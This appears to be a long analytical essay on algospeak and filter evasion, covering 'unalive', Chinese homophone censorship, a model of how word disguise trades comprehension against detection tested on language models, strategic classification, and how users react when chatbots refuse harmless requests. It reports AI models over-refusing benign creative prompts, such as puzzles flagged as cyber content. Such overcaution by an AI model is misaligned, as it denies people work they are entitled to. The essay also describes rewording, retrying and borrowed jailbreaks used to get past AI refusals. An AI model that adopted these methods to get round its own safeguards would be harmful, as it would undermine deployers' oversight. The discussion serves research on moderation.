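A polite word may last for generations, whereas the Weibo substitute overtook the original within hours. A deployer can also undo a block by deleting a line from a list. Speakers seldom go back to an abandoned euphemism because nobody can remove its taint that way, but members of the Instagram community did go back to standard spellings as they stayed longer.

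Avoiding a word may also make the word itself seem worse. In *Say what?*, an article in the Canadian student newspaper *Martlet*, Grierson (2026) argues that people who allude to self-harm or assault instead of naming it imply that the subject is shameful. Grierson refers to studies of euphemism but does not name any. Still, if the argument is right, a rumoured filter could create a taboo that outlasts the rumour, and people who adopted a substitute word to avoid the filter would then have a social reason to keep using it.

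### From "kill" to "unalive"

"Unalive" has spread further into ordinary English than most coded terms. Hughes and colleagues trace its popularity to a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which Deadpool uses the word to explain a murderous plan without saying "the k-word". The cartoon used it as a joke about avoiding a forbidden word, years before TikTok existed, and users later found a practical purpose for it.

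"Unalive" was also easy to understand. As Young notes, it follows a normal English pattern, adding the prefix "un-" to a familiar adjective. It can stand for "dead", "kill" or "suicide", so one term replaces several risky ones.

The journal *American Speech* covered "unalive" among its new words in August 2022. By February 2024 Hughes and colleagues considered it lexicalized, or established as vocabulary. They wrote that some people might now regard it simply as TikTok or Gen Z slang.

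There is less evidence of people using "unalive" away from social media. One documented case is a Seattle museum placard about Kurt Cobain, which visitors saw and CNN reported. TikTok's moderation doesn't apply to museum placards, so whoever wrote it probably chose the word out of tact. Aleksic also mentions pupils using the word in essays, but his account is second-hand and doesn't include a count.

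Evidence that people use workarounds in speech is mainly anecdotal. In *We are going to kill “unalive”*, the technology writer Dash (2026) recalls hearing people say "he unalived himself" about a suicide, and calls such language routine in everyday life. He also says that most people born in the 20th century whom he asks don't know what the word means, unless they have children or study internet culture. Both observations could be accurate if use depends heavily on age. Neither shows how often people say "unalive", or whether it is replacing "kill" and "died by suicide" or being used alongside them. Transcripts of conversations among people of different ages, recorded over several years, would be much better evidence.

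People who say "unalive" offline are no longer weighing the risk of a filter, so they would have no reason to stop if TikTok announced that "kill" was safe. In the formula, the disadvantage of rewording, c, has dropped to zero or below for them, because the substitute comes to mind first or feels gentler than the plain word.

The Palestinian watermelon shows how long a workaround can survive. Hughes and colleagues trace its use as a protest symbol to 1967, when Israel banned the display of the Palestinian flag. Israel lifted the ban in 1993. The watermelon emoji arrived in 2015, and people soon used it in posts about Palestinians, more than twenty years after the ban ended. Some of them may have wanted to avoid moderation or hostile searches, but for others it had become a Palestinian emblem they used even when they had nothing to evade.

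Dash wants people to abandon "unalive" and say what they mean. He objects that platforms are shaping how a generation speaks, and that misspellings, euphemisms and emojis defeat the filters some people set up to avoid distressing subjects. Someone who has muted the word "suicide" will still see a post about a person who "unalived himself". Dash doesn't measure how often this happens, but a filter based on a word list will miss words that aren't on the list. The reader could mute "unalive" as well, but only after coming across it.

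Grierson also calls for plain words. But a creator who goes first bears the whole risk of losing reach, while everyone benefits from clearer language. Dash concedes that going first may take courage and even some sacrifice. If newcomers drive the change, as on Instagram and Weibo, persuading established creators will help mainly by altering what newcomers see when they arrive.

### Governments that act against wordplay

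The Chinese state has moved against the substitutes themselves. On 11 October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign to standardize language online. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* (2024) reproduces the notice. The campaign targets distortions of the sound, form and meaning of words, invented internet jargon and "bad memes", and the abuse of obscure expressions. It focuses on prominent places such as trending lists, home pages and recommended content, and local authorities must open channels for complaints.

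The campaign's official purpose was to protect children and the standard language. Jiang's *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (2024), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, repeated that aim. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* (2024) cited experts who thought the regulator wanted to stem slang and abbreviations among Generation Z. The writers' organisation PEN International, in its statement *China* (2024), interpreted the campaign as an attack on the euphemisms, puns and code words that people use to get around censorship.

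These readings are compatible because a ban on obscure expressions covers political code words as well as teenage slang, even though the notice doesn't mention evasion of censorship. The ban also changes what counts as benign. If it prohibits disguised wording itself, a pun on a trending list becomes a violation even when its subject is innocent.

Many Chinese users thought the authorities had caused the problem. China Digital Times (2024), which monitors Chinese censorship, describes a flood of comments under a Weibo post about the campaign, many blaming censors and large platforms. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2024) summarizes the complaint: so many words were off limits that people had to use abbreviations, variant characters and homophones (words that sound alike). The comments came from people who chose to respond, so they can't show what most users believed. The Weibo study does at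 least support the link between censorship and substitutes.

The Ministry of Education extended the effort to schools. In November 2024, a commentator writing as 木须虫 (2024) reported that the ministry had issued a notice telling teachers and pupils to avoid improper homophonic characters in formal writing and in public. The commentator supported the measure, arguing that children may otherwise confuse internet expressions with correct Chinese. Schools can teach this distinction directly, which filters cannot do because they can only remove words.

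China's revised national language law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Education notice *教育部等九部门关于开展2026年国家通用语言文字推广普及宣传周的通知* (2026). The notice quotes an article of the law that sets aside the third week of September each year for publicity about the standard language. This is evidence of continued official interest in standard Chinese, but not of a legal ban on puns.

None of these accounts includes counts of homophones from before and after the 2024 campaign, so they can't establish whether it reduced their use. Earlier evidence suggests that any effect would be hard to sustain. Hughes and colleagues write that critics of Xi Jinping constantly invent new allusions as the authorities censor old ones, and they cite a report that Weibo banned sound-alike expressions in July 2020. Four years later, the regulator was still trying to remove such expressions from the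 trending lists.

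## What limits how far people can disguise their words?

Changing a word slightly may not get it past a filter, but changing it drastically may leave readers unable to understand it. Jan Fillies, Ronald Robertson and Jeffrey Hancock modeled this trade-off mathematically in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* and tested their model on seven language models.

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark described conversation as a joint activity in which speaker and listener draw on knowledge they share. When a speaker disguises words to evade a filter, the filter is a bystander the speaker wants to exclude. Every altered word gives the listener more to work out, and some listeners will fail or not bother.

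### The comprehension threshold

Let d be the amount of alteration, for example the number of altered words in a sentence. The researchers model the share of readers who still understand the sentence as

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))).

This is a falling logistic curve. It starts near 100%, passes 50% when d equals β, and levels off near zero, with α setting how steeply it falls. In a community where β is 3 and α is 1.5, 82% of readers would understand a sentence with two altered words, but only 18% would understand one with four. Shared background raises β, so people who have used the same coded terms for months can follow sentences that a newcomer can't.

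The researchers use the term "majority understandable modulation" for the point at which most readers can no longer understand a text. For a single text, it is the smallest d at which U(d) falls below 0.5, and they average these values over many texts. A shorter name is the comprehension threshold.

The researchers expect D(d), the share of altered messages that a filter still flags, to fall along a similar curve. The detection threshold is the point at which the filter misses half of them. The researchers predict that it is lower than the comprehension threshold, which would leave a zone where most readers understand the message and the filter usually misses it. If it were higher, a writer who altered enough words to get past the filter would already be unintelligible to most readers. A malicious writer would choose the d that maximizes U(d)(1 − D(d)), which the researchers expect to lie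 just below the comprehension threshold.

### Language models as readers and detectors

To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words containing common COVID-19 misinformation, such as the false claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. They checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each sentence as misinformation. They then had it pick the six words that contributed most to that decision. A researcher altered between one and five of those words, starting with the most influential, using each of seven strategies. This produced 700 items.

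Seven language models acted as both detectors and readers. As detectors, they judged three times whether each statement contained misinformation, and the researchers used the majority judgment. As readers, they tried to reconstruct each altered word, and answers more than 95% similar to the original counted as correct.

The researchers analysed GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in most detail. It took about 2.7 code words for half the statements to pass as acceptable, but only about 0.85 (a fraction because it comes from a fitted curve) to lose half the meaning. With one code word, the model recovered the original in only 40% of cases.

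| Strategy | Altered words before GPT-4o-mini missed half the statements | Altered words before it lost half the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling into another known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Sound-alike | 5.2 (beyond the range tested) | Not reached |
| Respelling into an unknown word | Not reached | Not reached |

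Small differences in the table mean little. The paper's comparison of all seven models gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for GPT-4o-mini's detection of code words, with no explanation, though both figures are far above 0.85.

For code words, emojis and paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini lost the meaning well before it stopped detecting misinformation. In the fitted curves for code words, U(d)(1 − D(d)), the meaning that survives multiplied by the share of statements that pass, never exceeds about 3%. With two code words, roughly a quarter of the statements would pass, but almost none of the meaning would survive.

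The predicted zone appears in only one row, respelling into another known word, and it spans less than half a word. Sound-alikes come close to producing the zone, since on the fitted curve five of them would get about 46% of the statements past GPT-4o-mini, which could still reconstruct most of the words.

In seven of the 49 combinations of model and strategy across the seven models, the detection threshold was within the tested range and below the comprehension threshold. In the clearest case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed half the statements after about 3.3 respellings into other words, but could still reconstruct most of the altered words after five. The other six cases rest on comprehension curves that fit the data less well, some very badly. This is weak support for the zone, and it comes only from disguises that stay close to the original word.

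The experiment does support the more basic claim that altering words makes them harder to detect and to understand. Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations, and comprehension fell significantly in 33.

It took more abbreviations than paraphrases to make each of the seven models lose half the meaning. This fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that moderators benefit when malicious users move from paraphrase to more fixed forms such as abbreviations, because these are easier to detect and harder to understand.

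### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment had no human readers. The researchers also used each model as both reader and detector, although algospeak depends on a difference between the two. A TikTok user who has seen "unalive" hundreds of times can understand it even if the filter doesn't recognize it. The researchers invented the substitutions in the experiment, so no community had learned them. The comprehension thresholds therefore measure how well a language model guesses an unfamiliar code, and provide little evidence about an established one.

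Text can pass a detector because the disguise has changed its meaning, which isn't successful evasion. If someone replaces three key words in a 12-word sentence with unrelated words, the sentence may no longer make the false claim, and a model may be right not to classify it as misinformation.

The test covered only English sentences about COVID-19, and the models it used are now old. Stronger models would probably decode more disguises, both as readers and as detectors, so it is hard to predict whether the zone would grow or shrink.

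Studies suggest that people can read text with altered letters well. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced characters with similar-looking ones. People could still read the text, but the performance of language systems fell by up to 82%. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge legibility and found that changes people could read harmed language systems more than the best-known attacks did. These results fit the predicted zone, but the systems tested were weaker than today's. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of statements in which five words had been respelled as unknown words.

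People also understand emojis better than GPT-4o-mini's results suggest. *Stimulus data and experimental design for a self-paced reading study* (Scheffler, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 63 German speakers read sentences word by word and answered questions about them. In some sentences, an emoji replaced a noun that has two meanings, such as "mouse". The emoji showed either the intended meaning or the other one, so a picture of the animal might stand for the computer device. *The processing of emoji-word substitutions* (2022) reports that comprehension did not suffer when emojis replaced words.

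Emojis that showed the wrong meaning slowed readers down. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Emojis can replace words in text*, frequent emoji users read them just as slowly as everyone else. An ear of corn for "porn" similarly requires the reader to get from the picture to a sound and then to another word. But in the German sentences, each emoji replaced a single concrete noun and another sentence set the scene, so the results can't show how people would cope with five emojis in a row expressing abstract claims.

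### When disguise is worth the cost

Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies when people will go to the trouble of altering an input to change a classifier's decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between players called Jury and Contestant.

Jury publishes a classifier that outputs 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant starts with an input x and may change it to y at a cost of c(x, y). A rejected Contestant would gain 2 by being accepted, so it makes the change only if c(x, y) is less than 2 for some y that the classifier accepts. An accepted Contestant changes nothing. This is the earlier condition (p − q)L > c with L = 2, and with p = 1 and q = 0 because Contestant knows the filter exactly.

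Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned a cost to each change based on how much revenue a spammer would lose by making it. Writing a longer message costs almost nothing, but removing the link or phone number defeats the purpose of an advertisement. A classifier designed around these costs was more accurate than a standard one, even when spammers adapted only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong. The researchers simulated the spammers' responses, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would react.

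### How a stricter filter can burden harmless users

Suppose a classifier blocks any post that scores t or more. A harmless post about debt scores 0.55 and a scam scores 0.85. Each altered word lowers the score by 0.1 and costs the writer $1 in time and lost readers. Publishing a post is worth $3 to each of 1,000 harmless users, $4.50 to each of 40 casual scammers and $10 to each of 10 determined scammers.

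| Threshold t | Harmless users | Casual scammers | Determined scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Publish without changes | Pay $3 and pass | Pay $3 and pass |
| 0.4 | Pay $2 and pass | Would need $5, so give up | Pay $5 and pass |
| 0.2 | Would need $4, so give up | Would need $7, so give up | Pay $7 and pass |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share of correct decisions from 95% to 99%, because the casual scammers drop out. This change costs the harmless users $2,000 in total, and the determined scammers still get through. At 0.2, the filter silences all 1,000 harmless users but none of the ten determined scammers. To stop those scammers, the deployer would do better to rely on something a scam can't easily omit, such as the payment details.

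Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost to people who deserve acceptance the "social burden". It is the average, over all such people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted:

B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | the person deserves acceptance].

In the example, the burden per harmless user is $0, $2 and $4 at the three thresholds. The users give up at the third threshold, but their burden is still $4 because the formula measures what they would have had to spend to be accepted.

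Milli and colleagues prove that when an institution becomes more accurate by allowing for people's attempts to adapt, it also increases the social burden. This holds between the threshold that is best if people never adapt and the one that is best if they adapt perfectly. They argue that institutions should usually choose a threshold between these two, and that earlier research had ignored the people who bear this burden.

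The proof assumes that acceptance is worth the same to everyone and that less deserving people need more effort to reach the threshold. If so, a stricter threshold excludes the least deserving applicants first. Harmful posts may not follow that pattern. A professional scammer can spread the effort of devising a good disguise over thousands of messages, while a bereaved person writes one post. A deployer who sets a stricter threshold may then burden users and gain little accuracy.

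The burden can also be unequal. If the same change takes one group of harmless users κ times as much effort as another, with κ above 1, and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the burden on the second group. This gap grows as the filter gets stricter. For example, someone writing in a second language might need $2 of effort to alter each word. At a threshold of 0.4, that person would need $4 of effort for a post worth $3 and would give up, while native speakers would pass with $2 of effort.

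Groups can also start with different scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the lending threshold therefore widened the gap between these groups in the burden of qualifying for a loan, although the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score.

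Comparing error rates can miss this kind of inequality. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that a classifier can accept deserving people from two groups at the same rate and still impose very different burdens on them. For example, a filter might wrongly block 3% of harmless posts from each group, but one group may only need to change a spelling while the other has to rewrite the whole message.

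### Can a filter be accurate without the burden?

Both original papers, which Moritz Hardt worked on, assume that people know a threshold exactly and adjust just enough to pass. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) challenges this assumption, noting that it would make scores bunch immediately above the threshold. American credit scores from 2003 showed no such jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. New York school exam results did jump at the pass marks, but only because teachers were adjusting the grades.

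An institution that assumes people know its rule perfectly will set an unnecessarily strict threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of models, this assumption leads to the highest social burden. They propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly mistaken version of the rule, so the optimal threshold is more lenient and the burden is lower.

That model is closer to the situation on TikTok, where users guess at the rules. But social burden doesn't include the effort people waste when they guess wrong. It counts only the least effort needed for a post to be accepted, which is zero if the plain version would have passed, even if the writer spent ten minutes disguising it. It therefore also leaves out any effort spent avoiding a filter that exists only in rumour.

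A deployer can also take the burden into account when training a classifier. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty for it to the training objective, so that the deployer can choose how much accuracy to give up for a lower burden. Experiments in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) suggest that this loss of accuracy may sometimes be small. Models with similar accuracy could impose very different burdens, and highly accurate models had consistently lower burdens than moderately accurate ones. This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' proof, which concerns moving the threshold of an otherwise fixed rule. A deployer that trains several models may find one that is both more accurate and less burdensome.

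Better detection of disguise can help harmless users too. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates lenders and borrowers who adapt to each other. When moderate lenders can't recognize faked applications, the simulation usually ends with strict lenders, good borrowers who all pay to look even better, and bad borrowers who all fake their applications. When moderate lenders can recognize every fake, 96% of starting points lead to moderate lenders and good borrowers who pay nothing. The researchers concede that perfect detection is a strong assumption.

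Even with imperfect detection, moderate lenders can survive if the share of good borrowers exceeds λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the loss from accepting a bad borrower and ρ is the gain from accepting a good one. With a loss of 50 and a gain of 10, the share must exceed 83%. The share of harmless posts on most platforms would easily exceed that, but the potential losses are also much larger. If a missed threat did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary post did good, more than 99.9% of posts would have to be harmless. Exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee a moderate outcome either, since only 15% of starting points led to one when 85% of borrowers were good.

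In *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025) argue that a filter can bring posts closer to what users think. They consider users who exaggerate to join a harmful trend. Suppose a user's honest opinion is at 2 on some scale, but they would post at 6 to attract attention. If the filter blocks anything above 5, the user posts at 5 instead. The paper measures distortion as the squared distance from the honest opinion, so distortion falls from 16 to 9.

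They prove that, by this measure, a filter never increases distortion compared with no filter. But they count distortion as zero whenever the filter would have blocked the honest version, because they regard any change to such a post as beneficial. A truthful post about a relative's suicide that someone has to disguise therefore adds nothing to the measured distortion.

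## What do ordinary users do when an AI system refuses a harmless request?

When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user can reply and explain, which a TikTok creator usually can't do. Some users explain, while others reword the question, send it again unchanged, take it to another model, paste in a known jailbreak or give up.

Rewording a prompt differs from algospeak mainly because no human audience has to understand the new wording. "Unalive" is useful on TikTok only if viewers know what it means, whereas a prompt can be as odd as the user likes if the model can still answer it. Users have less freedom when the chatbot itself refuses, because a disguise that hides the request from the chatbot also prevents it from answering. If a separate guard model blocks the request, the chatbot may understand wording that the guard model misses.

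Chatbot users also get faster feedback. They know within seconds whether a prompt worked, while a TikTok creator may wait days and then have to guess from a view count. In the formula (p − q)L > c, the user can estimate p and q, the risks with the old and new wording, by trying both. The burden c is usually a little typing, although some services limit the number of messages or penalize accounts for repeated violations.

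Conversations with AI systems are also private. Newcomers to Instagram and Weibo could copy the spellings they saw in other people's posts, but AI users don't see strangers' prompts, so they have to invent their own workarounds or look for them in forums and comment sections.

### Why an honest explanation isn't evasion

| Response | What the user does | Is it evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Truthfully adds the purpose or the missing context | No |
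| Rewording | Keeps the request but changes the words that seem to have caused the refusal | Yes, if the aim is to get past the filter |
| Repetition | Sends the same prompt again | No change of wording, but it takes advantage of randomness |
| Switching | Takes the request to another model | No, because the user leaves the filter behind |
| Borrowed jailbreak | Puts a harmless request inside a prompt designed to defeat refusals | Yes |

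Evasive rewording removes evidence that a filter could use to judge a request. For example, a student whose question about k-mers is refused might ask about strings of letters instead, which leaves out the biology. If the student instead clarifies that the question is for an introductory bioinformatics course, the request still mentions the biology and the model has more evidence for its decision.

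A classifier can't tell an honest explanation from a false one, because both may use the same words. Suppose that 2% of the people who send a borderline question have a harmful purpose, and that the system first refuses everyone. If 60% of the honest users and 90% of the harmful ones then offer an innocent explanation, about 3% of the explanations come from harmful users. If only 30% of the harmful users offer one, the share falls to about 1%. An explanation is therefore evidence of innocence only when harmful users are less likely than honest ones to offer it, and they can do so by writing a single sentence.

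A user's explanation for a request can be useful even if the model can't verify it, because it suggests what information the user needs. Someone who asks how to impersonate a celebrity online, and then mentions a marketing course, may want to know how parody accounts imitate a famous person's style and which laws apply to them. A model can explain that without giving instructions for deceiving the celebrity's followers, so it doesn't have to decide whether the course exists. This works less well when harmless and harmful purposes require the same information, as in parts of virology.

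A user who borrows a jailbreak surrounds an innocent question with text that other people wrote for attacks. At least until it goes out of date, a detector trained on known jailbreaks may flag the whole prompt, which may make the user look more dangerous than they did before the first refusal.

### Complaints on Reddit and Sora

AI companies' policies give users few official options when a tool wrongly refuses a request. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the published policies of 14 American tools that generate text or images, as they stood in late 2024. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned account restrictions, not blocked prompts. Only three of the 14 tools' policies mentioned feedback from users who thought a particular block was wrong.

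All 14 prohibited users from getting around the system's restrictions. A user who rewords a harmless request might therefore break the terms of service even though the request is allowed. That is still benign evasion, because the filter exists to enforce the rules about content. The companies didn't always treat rewording as an offence. The image generator DreamStudio told users whose pictures it had blurred that they could try a different prompt.

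To find out what users experienced, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums about six of the tools for words such as "censor", "block" and "refuse". They kept 1,123 posts about moderation in creative tasks, such as writing fiction or making art, and analysed a random sample of 130, along with their 3,839 comments. Users reported false alarms with five of the six tools. One user who wanted a portrait believed the word "headshot" had caused a block because of its violent meaning.

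Some users discussed jailbreaks and similar tricks for getting past false alarms. One complained about having to redo a message ten times to find the words that caused the refusal, which used up much of a limited message allowance. Another became so afraid of warnings that they stopped trying ideas and eventually stopped using the image generator.

Appeals, where they existed, were often slow. One user banned over image prompts needed five months to recover the account. Another, who used the image generator Midjourney, knew about support but said that each contact took time and effort. Rewording a prompt takes seconds, so an impatient user has reason to prefer it.

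These posts are good evidence of what can happen, but they don't show how often. People who complain on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average user, and the search terms selected posts about moderation. Judging whether a refused prompt was harmless also depends largely on the user's own description of it. Some of the posts praised the filters for blocking pornography, scams and hate speech.

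Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator and sharing app, exchanged workarounds in public. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analysed 254 English-language comments on 41 videos. Commenters recommended familiar algospeak techniques, including respelling, paraphrase and emojis, as well as writing in another language. They also complained that Sora blocked innocent videos, changed its rules from one day to the next and offered no appeal.

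Much of this advice wasn't clearly for benign evasion. Several tips concerned characters from a copyrighted cartoon, and OpenAI may have intended its filter to block those characters. Other tips would help equally with an innocent horror scene or a forbidden one. The comments don't show which videos people then made or whether the advice worked.

Sora users also criticized one another for videos that showed celebrities without their consent or treated dead people disrespectfully. Shen and colleagues conclude that users resist the official rules while enforcing rules of their own. The study doesn't establish whether the same individuals did both, but a community can evidently share workarounds without approving of everything people make with them.

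### Trying the same prompt again

Repeating a refused request can work because many AI systems don't give the same response every time. An image generator may produce a picture that its filter blocks on one attempt and an acceptable picture on the next. If each attempt fails independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − rⁿ. If r is 20%, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%.

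This randomness makes it hard to learn from a refusal. A user who changes one word after a block and then succeeds may conclude that the old word was forbidden, although resubmitting the same prompt would probably have worked too.

The most detailed record of repeated prompts comes from *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), a five-week study in which 13 queer artists in the United States had access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. A website logged their prompts, and the artists discussed their experiences in weekly workshops.

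The artists made 2,092 attempts to generate an image, and DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of them (19%). Of all the attempts, 593 used a prompt that appeared only once, and the other 1,499 used 325 prompts that each appeared more than once. The researchers report these shares as 26% and 74%, but by their counts, the shares are 28% and 72%. The 1,499 includes the first use of each repeated prompt, so 1,174 attempts (56%) repeated an earlier prompt.

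Most of this repetition wasn't a response to a refusal. There were only 401 rejections, so at least 773 of the repeats did not come directly after one. One artist entered the word "intimacy" 24 times to see what kinds of couple DALL-E 3 would depict. DALL-E 3 blocked five of the attempts, and none of the pictures showed a same-sex couple. Another artist did repeat a prompt to get past the filter, requesting a sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau three times because DALL-E 3 had rejected the first two requests.

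Some artists reworded prompts that were refused. One, who wanted to criticize the police, found that DALL-E 3 rejected several short prompts about them but accepted a more formal term, and built a satirical image from there. Others suggested sexual themes indirectly by referring to an artist known for gay erotic work or by replacing people with objects. Almost every tool whose policies Gao and colleagues examined, including ChatGPT, restricted sexual content, so rewording prompts to suggest sexual themes may not count as benign evasion, even when the art harms nobody.

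These 13 people were not typical users. One artist made 713 of the image attempts, about a third of the total, and Taylor and colleagues thought most of the group mainly wanted to test or break the models. The study is therefore better evidence of the methods people invent than of how often they use them.

More recent models also refuse harmless creative work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested how well AI models help design interactive stories, such as text adventures. Claude Fable 5 flagged four of the harmless prompts as "violative cyber content". One asked for a plot to fit an existing structure, one for a set of game rules and two for puzzles. The model gave the same result in several attempts, so repeating a prompt does not always help.

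The researchers got past some of the refusals they met across all the models by trying again, and past others by stating that the requested content was fictional. They don't say which method, if either, worked for the four prompts. Stating that a story is fiction is an honest clarification when it is true, but someone who adds "(in Minecraft)" to a real threat makes much the same claim falsely.

Koenitz and colleagues also did something close to switching models. They were using Claude Sonnet 5 to score their results, but it refused to rate another model's puzzle under two of their scoring prompts, so they kept the ratings they already had from the older Sonnet 4.6. Like the researcher at bede.im, they were specialists with access to several models.

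### What conversation logs could reveal

None of the studies cited here measures how often harmless users turn to evasion after a refusal. The artists' logs could show what each person did after each of the 401 rejections, but the paper doesn't report this. Collections of ordinary conversations would be more representative. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 68 test prompts from one such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and studied how models refused them, but not what the original users did next.

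A log study would have to identify which refused requests were harmless and then classify each user's next message. The classification would be difficult because a user may rephrase a question to get past the filter or just to be clearer. A deployer also couldn't tell from its own logs whether a user who stopped after a refusal had given up or switched to a competitor.

### How the wording of a refusal affects users

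People dislike some refusals much more than others. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate eight exchanges with a chatbot each, 3,840 in all. For every exchange, the participants imagined that they had a particular motive, either harmless or harmful. They then saw one of five kinds of reply:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related, safer information
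- partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out the details someone would need to act on it
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial compliance came second. Compared with a full answer, it lowered positive ratings, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Ratings depended far more on whether the reply matched participants' expectations than on the motive they had been assigned.

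The experiment ended after each reply, so it did not measure whether partial compliance reduces evasion. The participants were also playing a role and had no real need for the missing information. Partial compliance could still reduce evasion, because satisfied users have less reason to look for a workaround.

Another drawback of partial compliance in this sense is that the reply appears cooperative and gives no sign that anything is missing. A user who doesn't notice the omission won't try to evade the filter, but won't know to explain a legitimate purpose either. Someone who does notice may trust the model less. A reply that gives the safe information and identifies what it leaves out might avoid this problem, but might also lose some of the goodwill.

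In 2025, researchers tested nine models and found that they rarely used partial compliance. Several reward models, which score replies during training, also ranked it low. In a newer study, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most refusals were explicit and gave a moral reason. Many offered a safer alternative, but few softened the refusal with sympathy or tact.

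Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may influence whether people change their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase the request. This is plausible, since a user who is refused on policy grounds may look for the word that triggered the refusal, while one who is told of a specific danger knows what to clarify. But the study didn't test the idea on people, and its prompts were harmful, so it doesn't show how the models word their refusals of harmless requests.

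A reason for a refusal helps users only if it is accurate. In the Reddit discussions, users of three tools said they could ask the chatbot why it had blocked something, but that the answers made no sense. One user asked ChatGPT why a filter had censored one of four sketches of foxes, and it replied that it didn't know. If a separate filter blocked the picture, the chatbot may have had no access to the reason. An invented reason can lead users to remove a word that had nothing to do with the refusal.

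### Does explaining the purpose work?

Users who explain their harmless purpose usually get more help, according to a benchmark called CarryOnBench. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) planned 5,970 conversations around 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. They ran these conversations with 14 models, while another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the user. In some conversations it explained the purpose at least once, and in the rest it only objected, rephrased the request or made remarks such as "I see".

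For each request, the researchers drew up a checklist of information that would serve the harmless purpose, with 18 items on average. They removed items that could assist misuse. The score for a conversation is

U = (items supplied in at least one reply) / (all items on the checklist).

A second AI model judged whether each reply supplied each item, and a third rated how harmful the reply was, from 1 to 5. A conversation's harm score is that of its most harmful reply. The figures below average the published results over the 14 models.

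| What the user did | Checklist items supplied | Harm score of the worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the ambiguous request and got one reply | 24% | 1.7 |
| Included the purpose in the request and got one reply | 53% | 2.1 |
| Followed up without explaining the purpose | 35% | 2.4 |
| Followed up and explained the purpose at least once | 60% | 3.2 |

The gap between 35% and 60% is the best evidence that explanations help, because both figures come from conversations with several replies. Comparing 53% with 60% is less fair, because the first figure comes from a single reply. For 13 of the 14 models, the longer conversations covered more of the checklist than a single request that included the purpose, and the researchers conclude that accumulated context can work better than explaining at the outset. But several replies can cover more items even if none is especially helpful, since three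 replies that each cover a different third of the checklist would together score 100%.

After an explanation, a typical individual reply supplied only about 32% of the items, although later replies may have answered narrower questions. A user who wants one good answer would probably do better to state the purpose at the start.

The kind of follow-up also mattered. When the simulated user explained the purpose without asking again, the next reply supplied 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than that model's average reply. Asking again with the purpose included gave a similar gain, 14.9 points, but raised the harm score by 0.84, compared with 0.32 for the explanation alone. When the user objected or rephrased the request without adding context, the next reply supplied 7.1 points less than average.

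The simulated user rephrased requests openly and didn't try to hide the words that might have caused the refusal, so that result doesn't show that evasive rewording fails. Replies to remarks such as "I see, okay" scored even lower, which the researchers interpret as models becoming more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that such remarks contain no request.

Explanations also made harmful replies more common, though much more for one model than the other. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of conversations containing a harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first message to 12.2% in the conversations with an explanation. With Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it rose from 9.4% to 65%. Part of the increase comes from the scoring method, because a longer conversation has more chances to include a harmful reply. The difference between the two models still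 suggests that a developer can make a model responsive to explanations without making it accept every explanation. Both models are older than the current leading ones, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

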